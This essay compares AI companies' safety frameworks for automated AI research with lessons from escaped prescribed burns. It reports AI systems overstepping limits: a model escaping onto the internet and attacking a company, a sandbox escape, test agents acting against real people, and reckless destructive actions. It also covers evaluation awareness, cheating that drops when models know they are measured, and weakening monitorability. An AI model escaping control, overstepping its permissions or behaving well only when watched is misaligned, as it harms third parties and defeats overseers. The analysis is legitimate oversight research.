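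Others expect people and organisations to hold the process back for longer. OpenAI thought overall progress would probably lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Favaro and Clark described three futures: progress stalls; AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results; or AI systems build their successors by themselves. They considered a stall unlikely and thought the evidence pointed to people continuing to set directions. They wrote that even if AI research became fully automatic, a drug trial would still need years to reveal long-term effects, so most people's lives might change much more slowly than AI systems did.

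These views conflict less than they seem to, because a rapid loop inside a company is compatible with slow change outside it. They do disagree about whether the loop itself will keep accelerating, and much of that disagreement concerns judgement. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so it suits programs and speed tests but not choosing a promising research direction. Ord warned that progress on tasks without such checks might level off. Responding to a similar objection, Favaro and Clark argued that AI advances mostly by making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than through brilliant ideas, and that agents are already good at this.

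Favaro and Clark's argument makes a large speed-up plausible even if AI systems never develop good judgement. It gives much less support to a gain above 1, because the faster agents do the routine work, the more the pace depends on the remaining human decisions and the supply of compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public evidence makes it likely that AI has already sped up AI research considerably, but it does not show whether the gain is above or below 1. Cotra's one-year extrapolation could be right, but it rests on about a year of faster progress and assumes that progress will keep compounding.

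Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is.

### Whether there is a moment of ignition

A prescribed burn starts when someone lights the test fire, and the crew can still cancel it before then. AI research has no such moment if self-improvement includes every case in which AI helps to improve AI. Ord used the term this broadly, even for research in which people do nearly all the work. His examples include a 2016 method in which AI learned better ways to train neural networks, so by his definition the process started at least ten years ago.

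The gain might instead rise above 1 at some point, much as a forest dries out until a small fire can spread. But this would happen without anyone deciding on it, and nobody could confirm it until several rounds later. By then the company would be deciding whether to let an existing process continue, and research would go on by default in the meantime.

Some handovers of work to AI can be dated. Favaro and Clark linked two increases in code per engineer to such changes, one in 2025, when Claude began running code itself instead of only suggesting it, and one in 2026, when it began working alone for longer periods. Anthropic staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before the company announced it. A company also chooses when to begin a large training run, when to give its researchers the new model, and when to remove a human approval step from an agent's work.

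Each of these decisions can strengthen the existing feedback or shorten the generation time, and someone could refuse to make it. A company that brings a new model into its research every six months has half a year to study the effects of one model before deciding whether to bring in the next. If the generation time fell to a month, it would have to make each decision with only a few weeks of evidence from the previous round.

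## The rules AI companies have for proceeding and stopping

An AI company's safety framework is its published set of rules for which safeguards it must have in place as its AI systems become more capable. These rules mainly determine whether the company has to hold back a new model from its researchers or keep a human approval step. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) each have a framework that covers AI research done by AI. Each company wrote its own rules, decides whether it has reached a threshold, and can change the rules.

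### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in early December. The company considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
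- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

In the second case, capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect. That pace must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

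Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would therefore require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' output would produce a much smaller gain.

The pace can double whether the feedback gain is above or below 1. The condition about further acceleration is meant to distinguish these cases, and it is the hardest condition to check.

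Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which AI dramatically speeds up progress, but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic reasoned that the overall pace might then stay level. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that narrows a rule as it approaches the limit invites suspicion, although four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met anyway.

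### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force until February 2026, allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 replaced this rule with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other covers stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

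Anthropic's list for automated research includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better methods of attacking its own safeguards. The company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported completing the work on attack methods in October, almost three months early. But it measured success on safeguards against biological weapons, and success there is weak evidence that it can supervise thousands of research agents.

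The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model has no dangerous goals. By this stage AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument, so Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether the systems manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of risks from misaligned AI.

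Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

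Neither covers a close race in which a rival is careless or its safety measures are unknown, which is when a company is most tempted to hurry. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the choice to its managers.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision when they approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

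When Anthropic decides that a model used only by its own staff poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The model may already be doing research by then, and if the time between model generations fell to a month, its successor could be at work before anyone outside the company had read the analysis.

The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026.

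### A threshold met on expectation

Outsiders had doubts about Anthropic's assessments well before it declared the threshold met. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk as low in August, but with less confidence because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

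Anthropic made the declaration in the paperwork for its public share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two amendments to the prospectus. In the first, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, the company had written that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

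The policy lets the company declare a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which is a strength because proof would come too late. But the declaration has few consequences. The policy does not require a halt, and neither of the two situations in which it calls for a delay clearly applied, because OpenAI was close behind and there was no agreed way to judge a rival's safety measures.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has itself crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of what it expects to happen, it could argue that it has no such model yet and doesn't need the review.

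Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, had condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Unlike most announcements about AI safety, Anthropic's declaration at least reached the public in a document where a misleading statement can have legal consequences.

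### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either an agent that is better than human research scientists or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

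The second sign of Critical comes very late. The company would have to conclude that it had reached the level only after three months at five times the old pace, by which time it would have made 15 months' worth of progress.

At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it needs them during development, even if it plans no release, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards are. This difference matters a lot for automated research, because a model can speed up the research for months without leaving the company. On paper, the halt at Critical is the strictest stopping rule of the three companies.

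The framework's weakness is that it doesn't define the safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, criticises this gap and the lack of a criterion for what counts as a superhuman research scientist. It also notes that OpenAI had outside evaluators test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for hiding its abilities, but not for self-improvement. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has reached a threshold. At present, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards and the company's top management decides.

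OpenAI last overhauled its risk levels in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), it stopped distinguishing low from medium risk and began to study whether models can evade safeguards, copy themselves or resist being shut down. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, which *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked to competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

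### When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level

OpenAI's best-known trouble with a threshold involves cyberattacks rather than self-improvement. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said an OpenAI model had used a previously unknown flaw in the company's own code to escape onto the internet and then attacked another company. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High for cyber risk. Wildeford argued that if the model's behavior didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

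OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a later model, and published this conclusion the next day. Treating doubt as a reason to act is sensible, since tests can more easily miss an ability that a model has than show one that it lacks.

OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems safely. It said the pause came at "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This shows that a leading company can stop temporarily during a race. But the pause followed an incident that everyone could recognise, and a gradual speed-up in research may never produce such an incident.

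### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind bases its rules on critical capability levels. The September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. It sets two levels for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

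When a model reaches a critical level, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. For AI research, the company extended this approach in 2025 to large deployments inside Google because these "can also pose risk", according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Without the extension, the rule would not have covered these internal uses, which matter most for the feedback loop. The framework also recommends especially strong protection against theft for models at these levels.

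Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it later updated, described the main addition as tracked capability levels, which help it notice potential risks earlier. This version treats AI research together with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That makes sense, since a misaligned model with a large part in research could influence its successors. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, called the update an improvement but criticised the new governance section as thin and the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement.

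The table compares the three frameworks on automated AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Whether AI can replace its research staff; pace of progress | How much AI helps researchers; pace of progress | Whether AI can replace a research team; pace of progress |
| Pace that triggers action | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | "Substantially" above historical rates |
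| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Top management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| What must be in place | A published risk analysis; the safeguards are goals | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | An approved safety case before general release or large internal use |
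| What would halt work | A clear lead over rivals, or rivals with better protections | Reaching Critical without adequate safeguards | Failure to approve the safety case |
| Can the company change the rule? | Yes, by a vote of the board | Yes | Yes |

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That rate would fall just short of Anthropic's numerical test and far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind could decide that the same rate met its own threshold or that it didn't. Companies making identical progress could therefore reach their thresholds more than a year apart, or one might never reach its own.

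### The companies' case for flexible rules

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its unconditional commitments is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. When it rewrote the policy, the company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

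The argument is serious, but every leading company can make it about the others. If each says it would stop provided its rivals did, all of them may continue even though all would prefer to stop. Such promises work only if each company can check what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions hold.

Anthropic also argues that detailed rules go out of date. An earlier version of its rules required a full assessment every three months, which led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Lists of required safeguards proved too rigid, so the company now asks what a good argument for safety would have to show. Models have outgrown most of its tests within a year or two, which supports the case against detailed rules. But that is not a reason for the company to judge whether its own safety argument is good enough, and Anthropic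 says it would be best for third parties to decide.

A policy can be worded flexibly and still make firm commitments. A company could leave open how it will test a model, for example, but promise not to let the model do unsupervised research until someone outside the company has accepted the results. Early versions of Anthropic's policy combined flexible testing with a firm commitment in roughly this way. The 2024 edition loosened the testing methods but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

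### Outside assessors

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, and METR's successive reviews show how much the terms changed.

For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) carried out a preliminary assessment of the model's research abilities under an unpaid agreement. The assessment relied mostly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to test the model. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

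*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but requested only minor changes.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR used this access to assess the pace of research, and the redactions covered most of the assessment's key evidence. Publishing that evidence might well make the race worse, but the public may get to see less of the evidence as assessors learn more about the feedback loop.

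In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement could fill the gap that critics found in the testing of GPT-5.5 if at least one assessor's scope includes self-improvement.

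As the companies describe these arrangements, assessors can inspect, criticise and publish, but can't stop a training run or withhold a model from researchers. Banks take an examiner's findings seriously because a regulator can act on them. METR has no such backing, so its influence depends on how managers, employees and the public react to what it writes.

### What the law requires

Few binding rules cover automated AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law sets a level of automation at which research must stop.

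The companies handle some of their legal compliance outside the policies described above. Anthropic covers the California law in other documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California law and the European code of practice. Its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law, and a company that weakens practices like these may be acting legally even if it had promised to follow them.

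*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for new legislation. In it, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's own policy currently relies almost entirely on the company being willing to do so.

### The White House accord

The US government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside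 auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. That may be harmless if the auditors spend January learning how the companies work, but it could let each company agree with its auditor on a narrow task before anyone has defined an adequate one. The accord sets no limit on the pace of research, but it improves on company frameworks by giving six competitors the same dates, so none of them falls behind by complying.

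### Limits based on perplexity

The November 2026 proposals do address speed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. It says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

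Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman had not proposed a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for ignoring it. Downes (2026) wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this amounted to "saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, but companies are most likely to disagree about the parts that are missing. The Decoder reported that Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier suggested an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. Such a body could in principle check compliance.

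OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it gives probability p to the one that actually comes next, the loss for that fragment is −ln p. Averaging over many fragments gives the pretraining loss L, and

perplexity = e^L

If a model always gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model gives the correct fragments higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

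*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pretraining, and that other training methods mainly harness it. Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures as a first step, although they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to counting compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would include any efficiency gained in pretraining, which a limit on compute would miss.

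Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published its loss curve too. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

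The first and third objections are closely connected, because pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. A company that reached its limit could stop pretraining and put all its compute into reinforcement learning. Recent history supports Kaplan, since reasoning models, which arrived around the time progress sped up in 2024, owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity might therefore have done little to prevent that speed-up. Better scaffolds, which agents can write in an afternoon, wouldn't affect pretraining loss either.

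A more practical problem is that companies could game the test. The result depends on the test text and how the model splits it into fragments, so companies would have to agree on both. They would also have to keep the text out of the training data and let someone else run the test. These problems look solvable, but only with an independent checker, which OpenAI's proposal lacks.

Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan described it, would combine loss with other measurements, which answers part of the criticism. Unlike measures of research speed, perplexity can also be estimated before a large training run, because loss falls fairly predictably during pretraining. A company could therefore decline to start a run if it expected the model to cross a limit.

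## Which lessons carry over from fire to AI research, and which do not

The companies' frameworks for automated AI research, like the national standard for prescribed burns, set limits in advance, call for tests and name the person who decides. The escaped burns show how such rules can fail, but a failure is evidence about AI research only if its cause could also occur in AI research. Some causes were errors of reasoning that people could make with any plan. Others were wind, slope and dry grass, which have no obvious counterpart in a data centre.

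### Earlier comparisons

Lammie (2026), a forester, made the closest earlier comparison in *Stability Is a Rate*, a personal essay he wrote with Claude. Anthropic had reported that its engineers corrected or took over from Claude less and less often. Lammie compared this to fire suppression in the ponderosa pine forests of the Southwest, where frequent small fires cleared out the seedlings until people began putting the fires out and fuel built up for much larger ones. He argued that fewer corrections could mean Claude's work had become sound or that nobody could still correct it, and he did not claim to know which. A company could find out by planting known errors in its agents' work and counting how many its engineers catch.

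In Lammie's comparison, fire represents the correction, and the danger comes from suppressing it. With escaped burns, the danger is instead that people start a fire and then cannot contain it. *Controlled Burns for Organizations* (2026) does draw on prescribed burning, but applies it to change inside organisations, not to AI research.

### Plans and limits

The Las Dispensas burn escaped even though reviewers found every applicable part of its plan consistent with policy. The lesson that compliance does not make a burn safe carries over to AI research because it hardly depends on the physics of fire. Following a rule protects people only if the rule is right. According to the U.S. Forest Service review, training for burn staff concentrated on adherence to policy. An AI company runs the same risk when it pays an outside firm to check only whether it followed its own procedures. In February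 2026, Anthropic published the Risk Report that its policy required, but METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR was checking the substance of the argument, which is harder to do for AI research than for a burn. A reviewer of the Las Dispensas burn plan could have run the program CONTAIN and seen that the crew was too small. Nobody has a comparable one for testing an argument about automated research.

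A limit that is right when written can also become wrong later. Parts of the Las Dispensas plan did after contractors left heavy debris along the lines. Limits for AI go out of date much faster. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations it had made about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. It had since finished a better-informed assessment, and it referred readers to that.

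The remedy is harder to copy in AI research. Foresters can inspect the fuel when they recheck a plan, and they have no particular reason to recheck it just before the fuel becomes dangerous. A company tends to revise a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even if the model that technically crosses it seems harmless, but he expects them to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks they would still act if a model were obviously risky but technically under the threshold. An expiry date would help, much as the Forest Service now authorises ignition for only 24 hours at a time, because the company would have to renew the threshold on a date it had chosen before it saw the next model's results.

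### Tests that a model may recognise

The Las Dispensas crew lit their test fire in light fuel, before the driest part of the day, and learned little about the slope below. Tests of AI systems have the same weakness when evaluators use tasks with clear answers to predict how well a model will do open-ended research. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On another, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

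An AI model may work out that it is in a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Burn bosses do not have this problem, because grass burns the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5's rate of evaluation awareness as significant and added that the model did not always put its awareness into words. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

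The most detailed figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

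These figures appear in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is important because 43% is not a rate of deception. The choice might have been as innocent as checking an answer twice. An evaluator needs to know how the model would have acted if it had not suspected a test, which the 43% does not show.

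One small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. If the result holds up, an evaluator who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on that task almost fivefold.

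AI research needs a stricter version of the lesson about test fires. Lighting the Las Dispensas test fire on a typical slope, later in the day, would have corrected its main faults, but a realistic AI task is not enough if the model can still tell that it is being tested.

As with test fires, making an AI test more representative can make it harder to control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests.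 It had resumed most of its testing by the start of October. The new controls probably make the tests a little less realistic, just as a test fire lit in a damp corner by the road is less representative of the main burn.

### Crews and reserves

The Las Dispensas plan called for a crew that could build line at less than half the speed needed to contain a single escaped fire. In AI research, the people who review what agents do are the nearest counterpart to a holding crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents produce 80 changes a day and its reviewers can check 100. Every six months, the agents' output doubles and the company increases its reviewing capacity by a fifth.

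| Month | Changes a day | Changes reviewers can check | Share they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | all |
| 6 | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| 12 | 320 | 144 | 45% |
| 18 | 640 | 173 | 27% |
| 24 | 1,280 | 207 | 16% |

The reviewers start with spare capacity, but a year later they can check fewer than half of the changes. Throughout that year, the company would still meet a rule requiring it to be able to check 100 changes a day. Lammie similarly argued that a fail-safe is useless if it engages more slowly than the failure it should catch.

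A fire keeps spreading while the crew catches up, but code can wait in a queue for review. If the company bars the use of unchecked changes, slow review only delays the research. The danger arises when the company shortens the delay by letting some changes through unchecked or by having AI systems do the checking. Unlike fire crews, AI reviewers can multiply as fast as the agents they check, but copies of the same model may all miss the same mistake.

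The lesson about standby help carries over with little adjustment. Staff at Cerro Grande thought they could call on crews that nobody had put on standby, and the reserves for Las Dispensas were at a meeting nearly two hours away. An AI company's reserves include staff who can investigate an incident, outside assessors, and an older model it could return to. Several companies may need the same assessors in the same week. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI described its own incident as one of several across the sector. AISI needed several of its teams, and support from the National Cyber Security Centre, to repair its testing arrangements.

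An AI company has a further problem, because its reserves may depend on the system that has gone wrong. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Engineers investigating a faulty model might need its help, or have to work much more slowly without it. A company could test this by holding a drill with its newest model switched off.

### Windows, countermeasures and quiet periods

After months of cancellations, the Las Dispensas burn boss went ahead on a forecast humidity of 9 to 13% when the limit was 12%. Anthropic's estimate also spanned a threshold in August 2026, when it announced that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of its Risk Report, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators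 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. But Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which gave it a reason for its wording. The numbers alone are not enough to tell whether a deadline influenced that wording.

The evidence that narrow windows distort judgement in AI research is therefore weak, though they plausibly could, because a threshold that depends on judgement leaves room for pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described Anthropic's close threshold decisions as a matter of "vibes". He thought most turned out well, but disputed the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

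The windows also differ. Weather closes a burn window, and the burn boss cannot extend it. In AI, deadlines come from human decisions, such as a launch date, a reserved block of chips or a rival's next release, and a company can move its own launch date.

Some measures meant to control prescribed burns fed them instead. Crews at Cerro Grande lit more fire to contain what was already burning, and contractors at Las Dispensas left heavy fuel behind when they cleared the lines. Safeguards in AI research may also speed up the process they are meant to keep safe. A better way to supervise a model may make the model more useful, and a company that wants its safety research to keep up may hand more of it to agents. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment because it thought that publishing evidence of the process speeding up could speed it up further.

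The fires are a good reason to ask whether each safeguard could backfire, but they are not evidence that any particular safeguard in AI research will. Physics explains why burning out beneath trees dries their branches, but nobody has measured how much safety research adds to the feedback gain.

The piles in Gallinas Canyon burned for ten weeks under snow and ash before anyone reported smoke. An AI model stops when someone switches it off, but any mistakes it made in code, training data or safeguards remain until someone finds them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that screens for dangerous material. The gap affected protections against chemical and biological weapons and does not directly concern automated research, but it shows how long a company can miss a fault. The lesson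 still seems to carry over, because in both fields the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked that the alarm works.

### Where AI research differs from fire

Foresters can predict flame length from fuel, slope and wind, and the Forest Service lit about 50,000 burns in ten years. Nobody has a tested model of automated AI research, and METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Starting such research therefore calls for more caution than a burn boss needs, since burns escaped even when a planner could have predicted the danger but did not. Nor can anyone apply the escape rate of prescribed burns to AI. The fire record is also becoming less reliable. Moore acknowledged in the U.S. Forest Service review that fires were "outpacing our models".

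Unlike a fire, an AI system may act on aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, with internal signs that it was aware of overstepping. Burn plans don't cover the risk that a system behaves well only while it is watched, so copying their rules would leave AI companies with too little protection here. But developers can also train a model to cooperate and report problems it causes, which burn crews can't do with a fire. As cheema noted, Anthropic's constitution, in which the company sets out how Claude should act, asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. How much this helps depends on whether the training worked, which is harder to check when a model can recognize tests.

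A crew can usually see where a fire is from its smoke and flame. An AI company can record every command its agents run, which could give it a fuller picture than any fire lookout has. But someone has to interpret the record, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. This difference could therefore make it easier or harder for the company to keep watch. It clearly makes AI research harder for outsiders to guard against, because they cannot see a company's research speeding up unless the company lets them, whereas people in Los Alamos could see the smoke.

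A fire that crews cannot stop will end when rain falls or the fuel runs out. The nearest equivalent in AI research is that new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome these diminishing returns if AI automated the research. This remains uncertain, but a company that relied on diminishing returns to stop the process would be taking a large risk. Natural limits can fail even in a forest, as the district found in 2017 when the snow around its piles melted.

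A company can switch off the chips its models run on and stop a training run almost at once, while a fire crew may need days to put out a fire of a few hundred acres. This makes AI research much easier to contain than fire, provided that the models run only on chips the company controls and its managers are willing to stop the models.

Finally, AI companies compete, while one fire agency usually has charge of the land it burns. In 2000 the Forest Service suspended burning next to Bandelier but could not stop the park from going ahead with its own burn. The park's burn gave the Forest Service no reason to light one too, whereas one AI company's progress puts pressure on the others to keep up. If a company refuses to take the next step, the main effect may be that a rival takes it first. This makes a single company's go/no-go decision less valuable than a burn boss's and strengthens the case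 for limits that apply to every company.

### Three objections

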